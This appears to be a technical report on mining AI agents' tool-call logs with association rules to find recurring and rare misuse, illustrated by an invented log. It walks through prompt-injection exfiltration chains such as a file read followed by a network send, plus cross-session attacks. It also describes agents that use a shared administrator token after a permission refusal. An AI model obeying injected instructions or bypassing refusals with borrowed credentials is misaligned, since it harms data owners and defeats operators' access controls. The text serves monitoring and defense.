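# Association rule mining on AI agents' tool-call logs: finding recurring and rare misuse

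## What a tool-call log holds and what the mining looks for

Association rule mining searches a large set of records for things that tend to occur together. Three researchers at IBM gave it its present form in 1993 to find which goods shoppers buy on the same visit. Sequential pattern mining is a related method that also considers the order of events. Both methods work on any data made up of many separate records with several events in each, and AI agents' logs have that form. An agent acts by calling tools, such as a database or an email program, and each call can leave an entry in a log.

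Agent operators want to find misuse in these logs. Misuse here means tool use that breaks the operator's rules or causes harm, whether it comes from a user, an attacker or the agent's own error. Misuse that recurs often is easy to find by counting. But some misuse happens only a handful of times in a hundred thousand sessions, and the standard methods start by discarding anything that rare.

### Agents, tool calls and sessions

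A language model alone only produces output such as text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, describes an agent as a language model that has external tools and can plan and carry out a task independently. A tool call is one request by the agent to a program outside the model, with a tool name, arguments (the details of the request) and a returned result.

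Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems built on MCP, describes the protocol's three parts. The host is the application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Clients inside the host manage its connections to servers, which offer the tools. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments, and the model uses this information to choose which tool to call.

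Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on tool calls, uses a weather service as an example. The agent's application sends a request with the tool name "get_weather" and the argument "New York". The server returns the temperature in a line of text and a flag that shows whether the call failed. A failed call also returns a result, such as a message that a departure date is in the past, so a log can record failures like any other outcome.

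The protocol is widely used. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory.

A session is all the tool calls an agent makes in one run or conversation. By default, the rest of this report counts the sessions in which a pattern appears, so a pattern that an agent repeats ten times in one session counts once. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer marks where a session begins or ends. Its release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so the protocol no longer links one request to another. A server can still issue a reference, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back with later calls, but this links only the calls about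 that basket. The agent's application therefore has to record which session each call belongs to. Finding misuse would require this record even under the old protocol, because an agent may read from a database on one server and send mail through another, and neither server receives both calls.

### One log entry, field by field

MCP has no built-in audit trail, so somebody has to build the log. Shen and colleagues list the missing audit trail as a threat in its own right. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes the usual log as a semi-structured record in which code around the agent supplies fixed fields and the agent's work fills some of them with free text.

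Elastic, which makes search and security software, built such a log after giving hundreds of its developers a coding agent. The agent runs in the editor Cursor, which can start an outside program at set moments, such as just before the agent runs a command. Elastic's program writes one line to a file each time Cursor starts it. The table describes the main fields of the sample line in Elastic's *13 million tool calls*.

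| Field | Value in the sample | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2026-06-02T09:14:31Z | Date and time of the event |
| user, host | adeveloper, macbook-dev42 | The account and the machine |
| agent, ide | cursor, cursor-cli | The agent, and here its command-line version |
| model | some-model-id | The language model behind the agent |
| session_id | f3b9... | The session to which the call belongs |
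| hook_event_name | beforeShellExecution | The moment at which Cursor started the logging program |
| tool_name | Shell | The tool |
| command | npm test -- --watch=false | The argument: the command the agent wants to run |
| file_path, mcp_server | empty | The file or MCP server, for calls that involve one |
| final_status, duration | empty | How the call ended and how long it took |
| raw | the original message | Everything Cursor passed on, abridged in the sample |

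In this entry the agent is about to run a software project's automated tests, so the outcome fields are still empty. One tool call can add more than one line to the log because Cursor triggers another entry after the command runs.

In the first two months after the program's rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million of these events from more than 1,100 machines. The number of tool calls must be lower because of the double entries. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. Agents also constantly read ".env" files, which hold connection settings and often passwords, so a search for access to credentials returns a lot of normal work. Because a single alarming entry is weak evidence of misuse, it makes sense to look at combinations of entries.

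Elastic deliberately does not log prompts, file contents or the model's responses, partly so that developers would accept the logging. The log therefore doesn't show the agent's intent, and an attack on the agent would show up only in its tool calls. Wang and colleagues find a similar gap across the research they survey, where most logging systems keep operational details and fewer keep the agent's reasoning or permissions. Misuse is harder to identify without permissions, because the log may show what an agent did but not whether it was allowed to.

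Researchers have begun to mine these records. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) proposes a fuller record of each step, with the caller, its role, a summary of the arguments, the class of any error and the outcome. Its mining tasks include finding slow tools, repeated searches and the detours an agent takes after a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants where the agent will read it as an instruction. The paper also notes that the set of possible events keeps changing because operators add and remove tools while the agents are running. Shops face a milder form of this difficulty as their stock changes.

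### Recurring misuse and rare harmful chains

Recurring misuse is the same breach in many sessions. It often has a lasting cause, such as a badly set permission or a shortcut that happens to work. For example, an agent that is refused access to a file might, without any attacker involved, find and use an administrator's token (a digital key) that several people share. As long as the token is within reach, agents with similar tasks may well do the same, and the pattern builds up in the log.

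A harmful chain is an ordered series of tool calls that together cause harm, even if each call looks ordinary. Shen and colleagues call this a "parasitic toolchain". Their basic example is a file reader followed by a tool that sends data over the network. Agents have good reasons to use both, and each tool can comply fully with the security policy. But if an attacker gets the agent to read a private file and then send its contents to an outside address, the attacker has stolen data through two permitted calls. An attacker can steal customer records the same way, with a database query followed by an email.

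The taxonomy illustrates the chain with a case from early 2025, the "GitHub MCP Data Heist." In one account, attackers put malicious files into public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A developer's AI agent read one of the files, which redirected it to a second tool that sent out data from private repositories. Shen and colleagues also give another version of the case with the same order of a read and then a send, in which an invisible instruction on a web page makes the agent read a file of cloud credentials and post them in a GitHub issue.

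One of their recommendations is to monitor for sequences such as a file read followed by a network send. This is sensible where an agent rarely does both, but on a coding agent it would probably produce many false alarms, because an agent that reads some code and then files a bug report makes the same kinds of call in the same order. A watch list also covers only chains the operator already knows, and the operator can search the log for those without mining. Mining is meant to find combinations that nobody has thought to list, but rare ones are hard to find because there are so few examples to count.

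### From shop baskets to sessions

The reason is that the method was developed for retail sales records. Until the early 1990s, a shop's computers mostly held sales totals for a day, a week or a month. Bar codes let shops record what each customer bought on each visit, and *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) set out a way to search this "basket data". The paper calls each visit a transaction and each product an item. An association rule links items within transactions. The paper's opening example is that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk.

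In tool-call logs, the session takes the place of the shopping visit, and an item is the symbol that stands for a call, such as a tool name, or a tool name together with a class of argument. The fit is fairly natural, since Agrawal and colleagues already allowed for baskets that fill up over time, like a book club member's purchases over a month. A transaction does not have to involve buying. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) treats each fault in agent software as a transaction and the fault's attributes, such as its symptom and root cause, as the items. One of its rules links agents stuck in a loop with an incorrect stopping condition.

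The original method records which items are in a basket, but not their quantity or the order in which they were added. Those details matter little to a shop, but order matters in a log of tool calls. A session in which the agent queries a database and then sends an email looks the same as one in which it sends the email first, although only when the query comes first could the agent be using the email to steal the query's results. Sequential pattern mining can distinguish the two because it keeps the order of the calls.

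A pattern's support is the number of sessions that contain it (absolute support) or their share of all sessions (relative support). Before a search begins, the analyst chooses a minimum support, and the mining program discards every pattern below it. Agrawal and colleagues first tried their method on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, with the store's 63 departments as the items. They set a minimum support of 1%, or about 470 transactions, and a minimum confidence of 50%, meaning that a rule had to hold in at least half of the transactions to which it applied. They found seven rules, including one that 98.8% of transactions with tires also included automotive services. The two occurred together in 5.79% of all transactions. The rarest rule linked home laundry appliances to maintenance agreements, with a support of 1.25%.

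They gave two reasons for requiring a minimum level of support. Support corresponds to statistical significance, and a retailer is usually interested only in rules that apply to enough sales. A rule with too little support may be, in their words, "not worth consideration". That is mostly right for a shop, since a pair of products that few people buy together adds little to profits. The business reason fails for theft, because a chain of tool calls that has moved a customer database out of the company six times is worth knowing about, however small its share of the log. The statistical reason still holds, because six cases are a small sample.

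### An invented log of 100,000 sessions

The rest of the discussion uses one example log, and both the log and its numbers are invented. The log covers 100,000 sessions at a company whose agents look up customer records, compress files and email people outside the company.

| Pattern in the invented log | Sessions | Share of all sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer query | 20,000 | 20% |
| Compress file | 5,000 | 5% |
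| External email | 10,000 | 10% |
| Query and compress | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Query and email | 2,600 | 2.6% |
| Compress and email | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| Query, compress and email, in any order | 150 | 0.15% |
| Query, then compress, then email | 90 | 0.09% |
| Full-table query | 400 | 0.4% |
| Email to a never-seen domain | 500 | 0.5% |
| Full-table query and email to a never-seen domain | 8 | 0.008% |
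| "Permission denied" | 4,000 | 4% |
| Use of the shared administrator token | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| "Permission denied", then the shared token | 1,500 | 1.5% |

The counts overlap. The 1,200 sessions with a query and a compressed file, for example, include the 150 that also have an email.

The harmful chain in this log is a theft of customer data, in which the agent queries the records, compresses the result and emails it out. The three calls occur in that order in 90 sessions, of which 6 are thefts and 84 are harmless. In a real log, no field would mark the 6 thefts. Somebody would have to examine the sessions, separately from the mining, and label each one harmful or harmless.

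Tool names alone cannot separate the thefts from the other 84 sessions, and some logs hold little more than tool names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but makes arguments and results optional, warning that they may contain sensitive information. Suppose the invented company records arguments. A full-table query, which fetches every customer instead of one, then appears in 400 sessions, and an email to a domain the company has never emailed before appears in 500. Only 8 sessions contain both, always in the order query, compress, email. These are the 6 thefts and 2 harmless exports.

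The recurring misuse is using the shared administrator token after a refusal. "Permission denied" occurs in 4,000 sessions, and agents use the token in 2,500. In 1,500 sessions, the agent uses the token after the refusal. Agrawal and colleagues used a 1% minimum on their retailer's data, which would be 1,000 sessions in this log. The token pattern would meet that minimum, but the program would discard the 90 sessions with the ordered chain and the 8 sessions that contain all the thefts.

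## Preparing the log: sessions, items and arguments

Before mining starts, the analyst decides where a session begins and ends and what counts as an item. The support of a pattern depends on both choices. In the invented log, a query, a file compression and an external email occur together in 0.15% of sessions. The same calls could produce a figure above 90% if the analyst counted users instead of sessions.

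### Sessions, windows, users and organisations

A session is a sensible default because it usually covers one task, but the analyst needs to know where it ends. If the agent's application did not record a session identifier, the analyst has to guess the boundary from the timing or content of the calls. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, examined a month of traffic from an AI service they run and found that requests in the same workflow can be hours or days apart. Most sessions are short, but some last for weeks. A rule that ends a session after 30 minutes without a call would split many of the long ones. If an agent stole data with a query before lunch and an email after it, the theft would look like two harmless sessions. A longer limit avoids this, but the logging system then has to keep many inactive sessions open.

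A miner can also count one session several times. Software around an agent often shortens or edits the earlier part of a long conversation, and Zheng and Yang treat each such change as a fork that creates a new version of the session. Of the 5,951 sessions they sampled, 3,794 never forked. The others produced over 80% of all versions, which we calculate to be an average of at least seven each. If a miner treated every version as a separate session, it would count calls from before a fork repeatedly, and a single odd session could look like a recurring pattern.

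A sliding window does not need session boundaries. The analyst takes a fixed number of consecutive calls, such as five, and moves this window along the log one call at a time. A run of 40 calls gives 36 windows. Three calls in a row usually fall together in three of those windows, so one occurrence adds three to the support. But if ten other calls separate the query from the email, no window contains both, and the support is zero. Windows therefore work better for short routines whose calls are close together than for thefts, which an attacker can spread out with harmless calls.

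Counting by user combines calls from different sessions, but it also combines a lot of unrelated work. Suppose 2,000 people use the invented company's agents and each has 50 sessions. If queries, compressions and emails were spread randomly across sessions, about 92% of users would have all three somewhere in their 50 sessions. A full-table query and an email to a never-seen domain are rarer and share only 8 sessions in the log, but about 80 users would have both by chance, mostly in different sessions. The count would include a theft spread over two sessions, along with dozens of people who did nothing wrong. Grouping each user's sessions by day would reduce the chance matches but miss a theft spread over several days.

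If the unit is a whole organisation, its log becomes one large basket in which everything occurs together. This is useful only to a provider that can compare many organisations, for example to count how many have agents that use a shared administrator token. At the other extreme, the unit can be a single call. Anthropic used this unit when it studied agents on its public API, through which thousands of customers use its models, because it did not want to guess how each customer's agent was built. It could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. Association rules cannot be mined from such data, because a rule needs at least two items and each basket holds one. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but that is only one product.

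### Chains across sessions and subagents

Some attacks are deliberately spread over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lists files in one session, reads a configuration file in the next, summarises the credentials in a third and sends a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. Each session looks like ordinary work. If the analyst counts support by session, the full chain has a support of zero, so lowering the minimum support won't reveal it.

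Counting by user would recover this chain if the same person started all four sessions. Otherwise the analyst needs another link, such as a file that one session writes and another reads. Azarafrooz notes that systems often don't record where such a file or database entry came from, so this link may be missing too.

Subagents can split a chain of calls even when nobody intends it. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of a task, and its calls may carry a different identifier. If the main agent queries the customer records and a subagent emails them, the analyst has to add the subagent's calls to the parent session to see the chain. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from software developers who had agreed to publish their coding agents' logs. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one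 task to a subagent.

Elastic's program records when a subagent starts and stops, which helps with this. Many other logs are less useful, as Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture individual model and tool calls much more consistently than the connections between agents. Even in a complete record, the calls of the whole session may have no single correct order, because subagents can work at the same time.

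### Choosing the item

An item can be a tool name, a tool name with a class of argument, or a broad category such as read, write or network. Tool names are the easiest choice because nearly every log has them, but they work badly for coding agents. Their shell tool runs whatever command the agent writes, from listing a folder to copying it to another computer. The table shows how Baumann and colleagues divide the 1,996,558 tool calls in their collection.

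| Type of call | Calls | Share | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Shell: other programs | 313,837 | 15.7% | docker, gcloud, sed |
| File read | 294,394 | 14.7% | |
| File edit | 279,413 | 14.0% | |
| Shell: file commands | 245,291 | 12.3% | ls, cat, cp, rm |
| Shell: version control | 208,746 | 10.5% | git, gh |
| Text search | 154,160 | 7.7% | grep, rg |
| Shell: build and run | 117,014 | 5.9% | python, npm, make |
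| Subagents and task lists | 113,675 | 5.7% | |
| File write | 46,106 | 2.3% | |
| Shell: network | 31,556 | 1.6% | curl, ssh, scp |
| MCP tools | 27,327 | 1.4% | |
| All others | 165,039 | 8.3% | web search, questions to the user |

The five shell rows add up to 916,444 calls, or 46% of the total. If the item were only the tool name, all of these calls would be recorded as "shell". They must include many thousands of different commands, since paths and options vary between the 700 or so code repositories in the collection. We calculate that an average session has about 110 calls, around 50 of them in the shell. "Shell" is therefore likely to appear in nearly every session, so a rule that file reads go with shell commands would be true but would not help find misuse.

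Splitting shell calls into categories helps, but the boundaries are rough. Commands that obviously use the network make up only about one in 29 shell calls, but git can also upload code to an outside server, and a short Python program can send data anywhere. An analyst who mined only the "network" category for signs of data theft would miss both routes.

The choice of category also affects simple comparisons between logs. File reads outnumber shell commands by about four to one in Elastic's log, but in SWE-chat shell commands outnumber file reads by about three to one. This may be partly because Elastic's agents run in Cursor, while about 69% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code. But when an agent reads a file with the shell command "cat", SWE-chat counts the call as a shell command. The analyst therefore needs to decide which calls count as reads before interpreting a support of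 30% for "read".

Very specific items, by contrast, can be too rare to meet the minimum support. Elastic found more than 300 MCP servers in use among nearly 900 people, and 86% of the servers had only one or two users each. If the analyst counted by user and set the minimum support at 1%, a pattern would need about nine users. No tool on those rarely used servers could reach that threshold, whatever it was doing. Grouping tools by function would help, so that ten different messaging tools all became "send message".

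Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format don't necessarily mean the same thing, so grouping takes care. One email tool might send a message immediately while another saves a draft for a person to approve, and only the first could complete a theft without a person's approval. A tool's meaning can also change while the log is growing. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* treats how to define a frequent pattern under these conditions as an open question. At a minimum, the analyst needs a dated list of tool names, because a tool renamed halfway through the year would otherwise become two items with half the support each.

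Choosing the categories that people can apply most consistently favours categories that are too broad. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) labels the steps in an agent's work by their function instead of by tool name. Two separate runs of a language model labelled 32 sessions and agreed almost completely, with an overlap of 0.982. The paper does not present this as proof that the labels are useful, because merging all the labels into one made the agreement even higher by leaving the runs no other label to choose.

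### How much of the argument to keep

There are many ways to record more than the tool name but less than the full text of a call. *CIPO* (2026), a method that finds recurring series of calls and turns them into reusable skills for an agent, keeps the names of the arguments and drops their values. Two calls that read different files become the same item as long as both supply a file path. This works well for finding routines, since the particular file rarely matters to a routine. But it drops the information that is important for finding misuse, because reading a public help page becomes the same item as reading the company's passwords, and emailing a colleague becomes the same item as emailing a stranger.

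Keeping the full value makes items too specific. Suppose the six thefts in the invented log sent data to six different domains. If the item included the exact domain, the miner would find six separate patterns, each with a support of one session. A class of argument, such as "a domain the company has never emailed before", groups the six into one pattern. For a database query, the useful class may be whether it covers one record or the whole table, and for a file, whether it holds credentials.

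These classes need testing against real entries. Elastic first searched for credential files by matching "credentials" anywhere in the file name, which also matched ordinary project plans. The team then limited the search to files with exactly that name, with or without an extension. Some classes may also need a count. Elastic suggests that if a machine normally shows about four reads of credential files a day, twenty in an hour from outside the project folder would be worth investigating. Basket data does not record quantity, so the analyst would have to create a separate item for "many credential reads".

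The log also limits which classes are possible. Elastic does not log file contents, so an analyst could make an item from a file's path or a shell command, but not from whether the file contained customer data. That information is hard to add later. It is also safer to keep the original entries and derive the items from a copy because, as Wang and colleagues note, an analysis cannot recover evidence that an earlier step removed.

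More detailed items create more possible combinations. One collection used in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) has 2,084 tools but only 999 sessions. By our calculation, those tools form nearly 2.2 million possible pairs, so most pairs can never occur and many of the rest will occur only once, sometimes by chance. Adding classes of argument would make this worse.

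One compromise is to enter each call at several levels of detail, so that one email adds the items "network", "email" and "email to a never-seen domain". The miner can then find a pattern at whichever level has enough support. The analyst has to filter out the resulting rules that are true by definition, such as "an email to a never-seen domain goes with an email".

### A test of tool names against content

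Zavrak offers some evidence on whether arguments are worth this effort. The study trained programs to classify sessions as attacked or harmless, using either metadata or content. The metadata were the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments that reveals almost nothing about their meaning. For the content, a language model converted the text of the arguments and responses into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.

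The main data were 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security test with 80 tasks such as managing files and searching databases. In the attacked sessions, somebody had altered the arguments passed to a tool, the results it returned, or both. The classifier was a neural network that treats each session as a graph, where each call is a point and lines connect calls that follow each other or share data.

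Zavrak measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives each session a score, and the operator flags every session above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sessions. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

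| Information used | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

On tasks that were absent from the training data, a classifier using metadata put the attacked session first in only 64% of such pairs, compared with 89% for one using content. The random split gave much better results because sessions from the same task could be in both the training and the test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier could learn which tools went with which task and do well without learning much about attacks. This raised the metadata score by 0.258 and the content score by 0.101. The 64% figure for metadata is also rough, because a second type of network had the same average of 0.640 with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

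The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the arguments and results of tool calls rather than which tools are called, which favours a classifier that reads content over one that reads only tool names. A theft that adds an unexpected email to a session might be easier to spot from tool names. All the attacked sessions also came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the content classifier may have partly learned that model's writing style. In one run, even with content, the better of the two networks caught only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered arguments alone, compared with 87% of those that altered both arguments and results.

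Zavrak tested classifiers trained on labelled sessions, not association rules, so any implication for rule mining is an inference. If a classifier with thousands of labelled examples can barely separate attacks from normal work by tool names, a miner that counts the same names without labels will probably do no better on similar attacks. It seems reasonable to include arguments where the log has them. But a miner cannot count a sentence turned into hundreds of numbers as an item, so the analyst still has to choose classes by hand or find some way to group similar calls.

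### Retries, parallel calls and missing records

Before counting, the analyst also has to turn log entries into tool calls. In Elastic's setup, one successful shell command can produce three entries: one before it runs, one after, and a general entry for any tool call that succeeds. If each entry became an item in a sequence, one command would look like several in a row. To avoid this, the analyst can keep one entry per call, using the entry from before the command to study what the agent attempted or the one from after it to study what happened.

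When an agent sends the same email three times because the server is slow, it is still doing one thing. The repeats triple the count of calls but don't change the count of sessions. It makes sense to merge repeated calls if the tool, the arguments and the access rights are all the same. In the invented log's recurring misuse, however, the agent is refused and then tries again with the shared administrator token. If the analyst merged all retries, or kept only successful calls, the refusal would disappear from the data, and the pattern could no longer be found in its 1,500 sessions.

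Many agents make several calls at once and wait for all the results. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) describes 1,170 artificial records of agents doing scientific research, in which messages that called tools made 3.27 calls on average and 13 at most. The order of the log entries within such a batch has little meaning. An email cannot contain the results of a query in the same batch, because the agent wrote the email before the results came back. The analyst should therefore give all the calls in a batch the same position in the sequence.

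Each result also has to be matched to the right call. Logs normally use a call identifier for this, but in 723 of Guo's 1,170 records the same identifier appears more than once, and one identifier appears 36 times. The identifiers are unique only within a batch. A program that treats them as unique across the whole record can attach a result to the wrong call without any warning, so "permission denied" might be attached to a harmless search instead of the database query that the system refused. Eleven calls also have no tool name. The records are synthetic, and real logs may have more or fewer of these faults, but checking for repeated identifiers is easy.

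Missing entries are harder to notice. Elastic designed its program to let a developer's agent keep running when logging fails, which can leave a gap in the log. Cursor reads the logging instructions only when it starts, so machines where nobody had restarted it recorded nothing, even though Elastic's deployment software showed that everything was in place. A developer with administrator rights can also switch off logging or edit the log file before it leaves the machine. Elastic suggests looking for machines that are active but have stopped sending entries.

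Small losses matter more for chains than for single calls, because a chain disappears when any one of its calls is missing. If the invented log lost 5% of its entries at random, about 77 of the 90 ordered chains would remain, and the chance that all six thefts were still complete would be only 40%. Real losses may not be random, because someone misusing an agent has more reason than others to interfere with the log.

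Whole sessions can also be missing. Elastic's log has none from developers who use Cursor through a personal login. SWE-chat generally omits sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, so it probably underrepresents failures. About 16% of its sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. A habit found in a tenth of that team's sessions, and nowhere else, would have a support of about 1.6% in the whole collection and would pass a 1% minimum. Reporting the number of users or teams behind a pattern, alongside the number of sessions, would reveal such cases.

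### The same thefts at different levels of detail

In the invented log, the choice of item changes the support of the theft pattern by a factor of more than 300, although the thefts stay the same.

| Pattern in the invented log | Sessions | Thefts among them | Share that are thefts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Query and email, in any order | 2,600 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Query, compress and email, in any order | 150 | 6 | 4% |
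| Query, then compress, then email | 90 | 6 | 7% |
| Full-table query and email to a never-seen domain | 8 | 6 | 75% |

Somebody might take a day to read all 90 sessions that contain the coarse chain, which uses only tool names in order. Reading the 8 sessions that contain the detailed pattern might take an hour and would turn up the same six thefts. But a miner would find the detailed pattern only if the minimum support were 8 or lower, while it would find the coarse chain with any minimum up to 90.

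The detailed pattern also depends on the company choosing the right classes in advance. It would miss a thief who copied the customer table in small portions or emailed it to an account at a familiar supplier. The sessions with the coarse chain would still include that theft, so both sets of items are worth keeping.

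## Computing support, confidence and lift

After the analyst turns each session into a set of items, the mining is mostly counting. An association rule has the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of items that do not overlap. For example, the rule "query and compress → email" links sessions that have a customer query and a compressed file to external emails. Agrawal and colleagues allowed only one item after the arrow, and *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) extended the definition to several. The arrow does not mean that X causes Y, or even that X comes first.

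### Three formulas and three rules

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support | sessions with X and Y ÷ all sessions |
| Confidence | sessions with X and Y ÷ sessions with X |
| Lift | confidence ÷ share of all sessions with Y |

In the invented log, the rule from "permission denied" to the shared administrator token has a support of 1,500 out of 100,000 sessions, or 1.5%. This assumes that in every session with both, the token is used at least once after a refusal. The rule's confidence is 1,500 out of the 4,000 sessions with a refusal, or 37.5%. Agents use the token in 2.5% of all sessions, so the lift is 37.5% divided by 2.5%, or 15. This means an agent is 15 times as likely to use the token in a session with a refusal as in an average session.

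The table gives the same figures for two rules that bear on the thefts.

| Rule in the invented log | Sessions with X | Sessions with Y | Sessions with both | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token rule: "permission denied" → shared token | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 37.5% | 15 |
| Email rule: query and compress → external email | 1,200 | 10,000 | 150 | 0.15% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
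| Full-table rule: full-table query → email to a never-seen domain | 400 | 500 | 8 | 0.008% | 2% | 4 |

Lift is also the number of sessions with both parts divided by the number we would expect if the parts were unrelated. If full-table queries were unrelated to emails to never-seen domains, we would expect 0.5% of the 400 sessions with such a query, or 2 sessions, to also have such an email. The log has 8, so the lift is 4. For the email rule, the expected number is 120 and the actual number is 150, so the lift is 1.25. A lift of 1 means the two parts occur together as often as unrelated items would, and a lift below 1 means they occur together less often.

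### Confidence is not the chance of harm

The full-table rule's confidence of 2% is the chance that a session with the first part of the rule also contains the second, which is 8 out of 400 here. It doesn't measure the chance of theft, which is 75% among sessions that match the whole rule. The email rule has about six times the confidence, but only 4% of the sessions that match it are thefts. An analyst who sorted the rules from highest to lowest confidence would therefore read the most suspicious sessions last.

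Support, confidence and lift depend on only four numbers: the total number of sessions and the numbers with X, with Y and with both. They therefore don't measure severity or intent. All four numbers would be the same if the six thefts had been harmless exports to a new auditor, and the same whether each theft took a hundred customer records or a million. The token rule would still have a lift of 15 if the company had instructed its agents to use the administrator token after a refusal.

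Confidence doesn't measure how bad the matching sessions are, so a security team has to get that information from somewhere else. This limitation matters less in a shop. *Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) explains that high confidence means a marketing campaign based on a rule would work often enough.

Confidence can measure harm only if someone has already found and labeled the harmful sessions. If the analyst adds "theft" as an item to the six stolen-data sessions, the rule "full-table query and never-seen domain → theft" has a confidence of 75%. Its lift is 12,500 because thefts make up only 0.006% of the log.

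### When the second item is common

Confidence can be misleading as a measure of association. In an example from Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 25% of a grocery store's baskets contain tea, 90% contain coffee and 20% contain both. The rule "tea → coffee" has a confidence of 80%, which is high but below the 90% of all baskets that contain coffee. Customers who buy tea are therefore less likely than average to buy coffee, and the lift is 0.89.

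Coding agents use the shell so often that many rules predicting shell use would have high confidence even without a positive association. Suppose that agents use the shell in 95% of all sessions and in 93% of sessions in which they read a credential file. The rule "credential file → shell" would have a confidence of 93%, which might look alarming. Its lift would be 0.98, meaning that shell use is slightly less likely in those sessions than in sessions overall.

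Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, compared a month of sales from a grocery store, with 9,835 transactions and 169 categories of goods, to a similar set of artificial transactions in which every item was independent of the others. In both sets, confidence rose as the second item became more common. They found that this effect dominated the measure even in the real sales, which makes confidence a poor way to rank rules.

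A minimum confidence can also remove strong associations when the second item is uncommon. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 200 drink tea and 120 use honey. Half of the tea drinkers use honey, compared with 2.5% of the others. The rule "tea → honey" has a lift of about 4.2, but a minimum confidence of 70% would remove it.

The token rule has the same problem. Its confidence of 37.5% is below the 50% minimum from the 1993 retail test, so the miner would discard it despite its lift of 15. The miner would keep the reversed rule, "shared token → permission denied", which has a confidence of 60% because 1,500 of the 2,500 sessions with the token also have a refusal. An analyst who uses a minimum confidence should set it low, or at least check both directions.

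Basket data also records only what is present. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein note that support and confidence together cannot express a negative rule, such as that people who buy batteries do not usually buy cat food. In a tool-call log, a missing call may be the most important part of the misuse, for example when an agent makes a payment without the usual approval. A miner can find this only if the analyst adds an item for "payment without approval".

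### Where lift goes wrong

Lift corrects for common items. It is the share of sessions with both X and Y, divided by the product of the share with X and the share with Y, so swapping X and Y doesn't change it. "Permission denied → shared token" and "shared token → permission denied" both have a lift of 15. We therefore need the order of the calls, not just lift, to tell whether a refusal usually leads to the token or the token usually leads to a refusal.

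Lift is also unstable when counts are small. If one more session matched the full-table rule and the totals for its two parts stayed the same, the lift would rise from 4 to 4.5. One more session for the token rule would raise its lift only from 15 to 15.01. If two tools each appear in just one session of the invented log, and it is the same session, their lift is 100,000. That is the highest lift any pair of items can have in a log of that size, even though it is based on a single session.

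Unrelated items that are rare often have a high lift by chance. Hahsler and Hornik describe two unrelated items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 transactions. On average, they appear together in one transaction, but there is a 26% chance that they do so in two or more, which gives a lift of at least 2. A log with many tools has thousands of such pairs. In the artificial grocery data, which contained no real associations, 50 rules had a lift above 2 even with a minimum support of 0.1%.

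They also found that the highest lifts always lay close to the minimum support, so a small change in the minimum produces a different list of top rules. This makes it harder to look for rare misuse, because sorting by lift brings rare combinations to the top but mixes real thefts with coincidences. A combination that appears in 8 sessions instead of the expected 2 has a lift of 4, but a significance test is needed to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

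Adding unrelated sessions also changes lift, even if the agents that handle customer data behave as before. Suppose the invented company adds 100,000 sessions from an agent that only answers questions about opening hours and never queries, compresses or emails anything. The email rule's confidence stays at 12.5%, but its lift doubles to 2.5 because external emails now occur in 5% of sessions instead of 10%. The full-table rule's lift also doubles, to 8. Two calls that were unrelated in the old log, with a lift of 1, would now have a lift of 2.

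Combining different groups can reverse an association, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Association Analysis* describes a store where 55% of customers who buy a high-definition television also buy an exercise machine, compared with 45% of other customers. But among students the figures are 10% and 11.8%, and among working adults they are 57.7% and 58.1%, so television buyers in each group are slightly less likely to buy the machine. The combined figures show the opposite because working adults are more likely than students to buy each product. Combining logs from coding agents and customer service agents could reverse associations between tools in the same way, so it makes sense to calculate support, confidence and lift separately for each kind of agent.

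### Leverage and conviction

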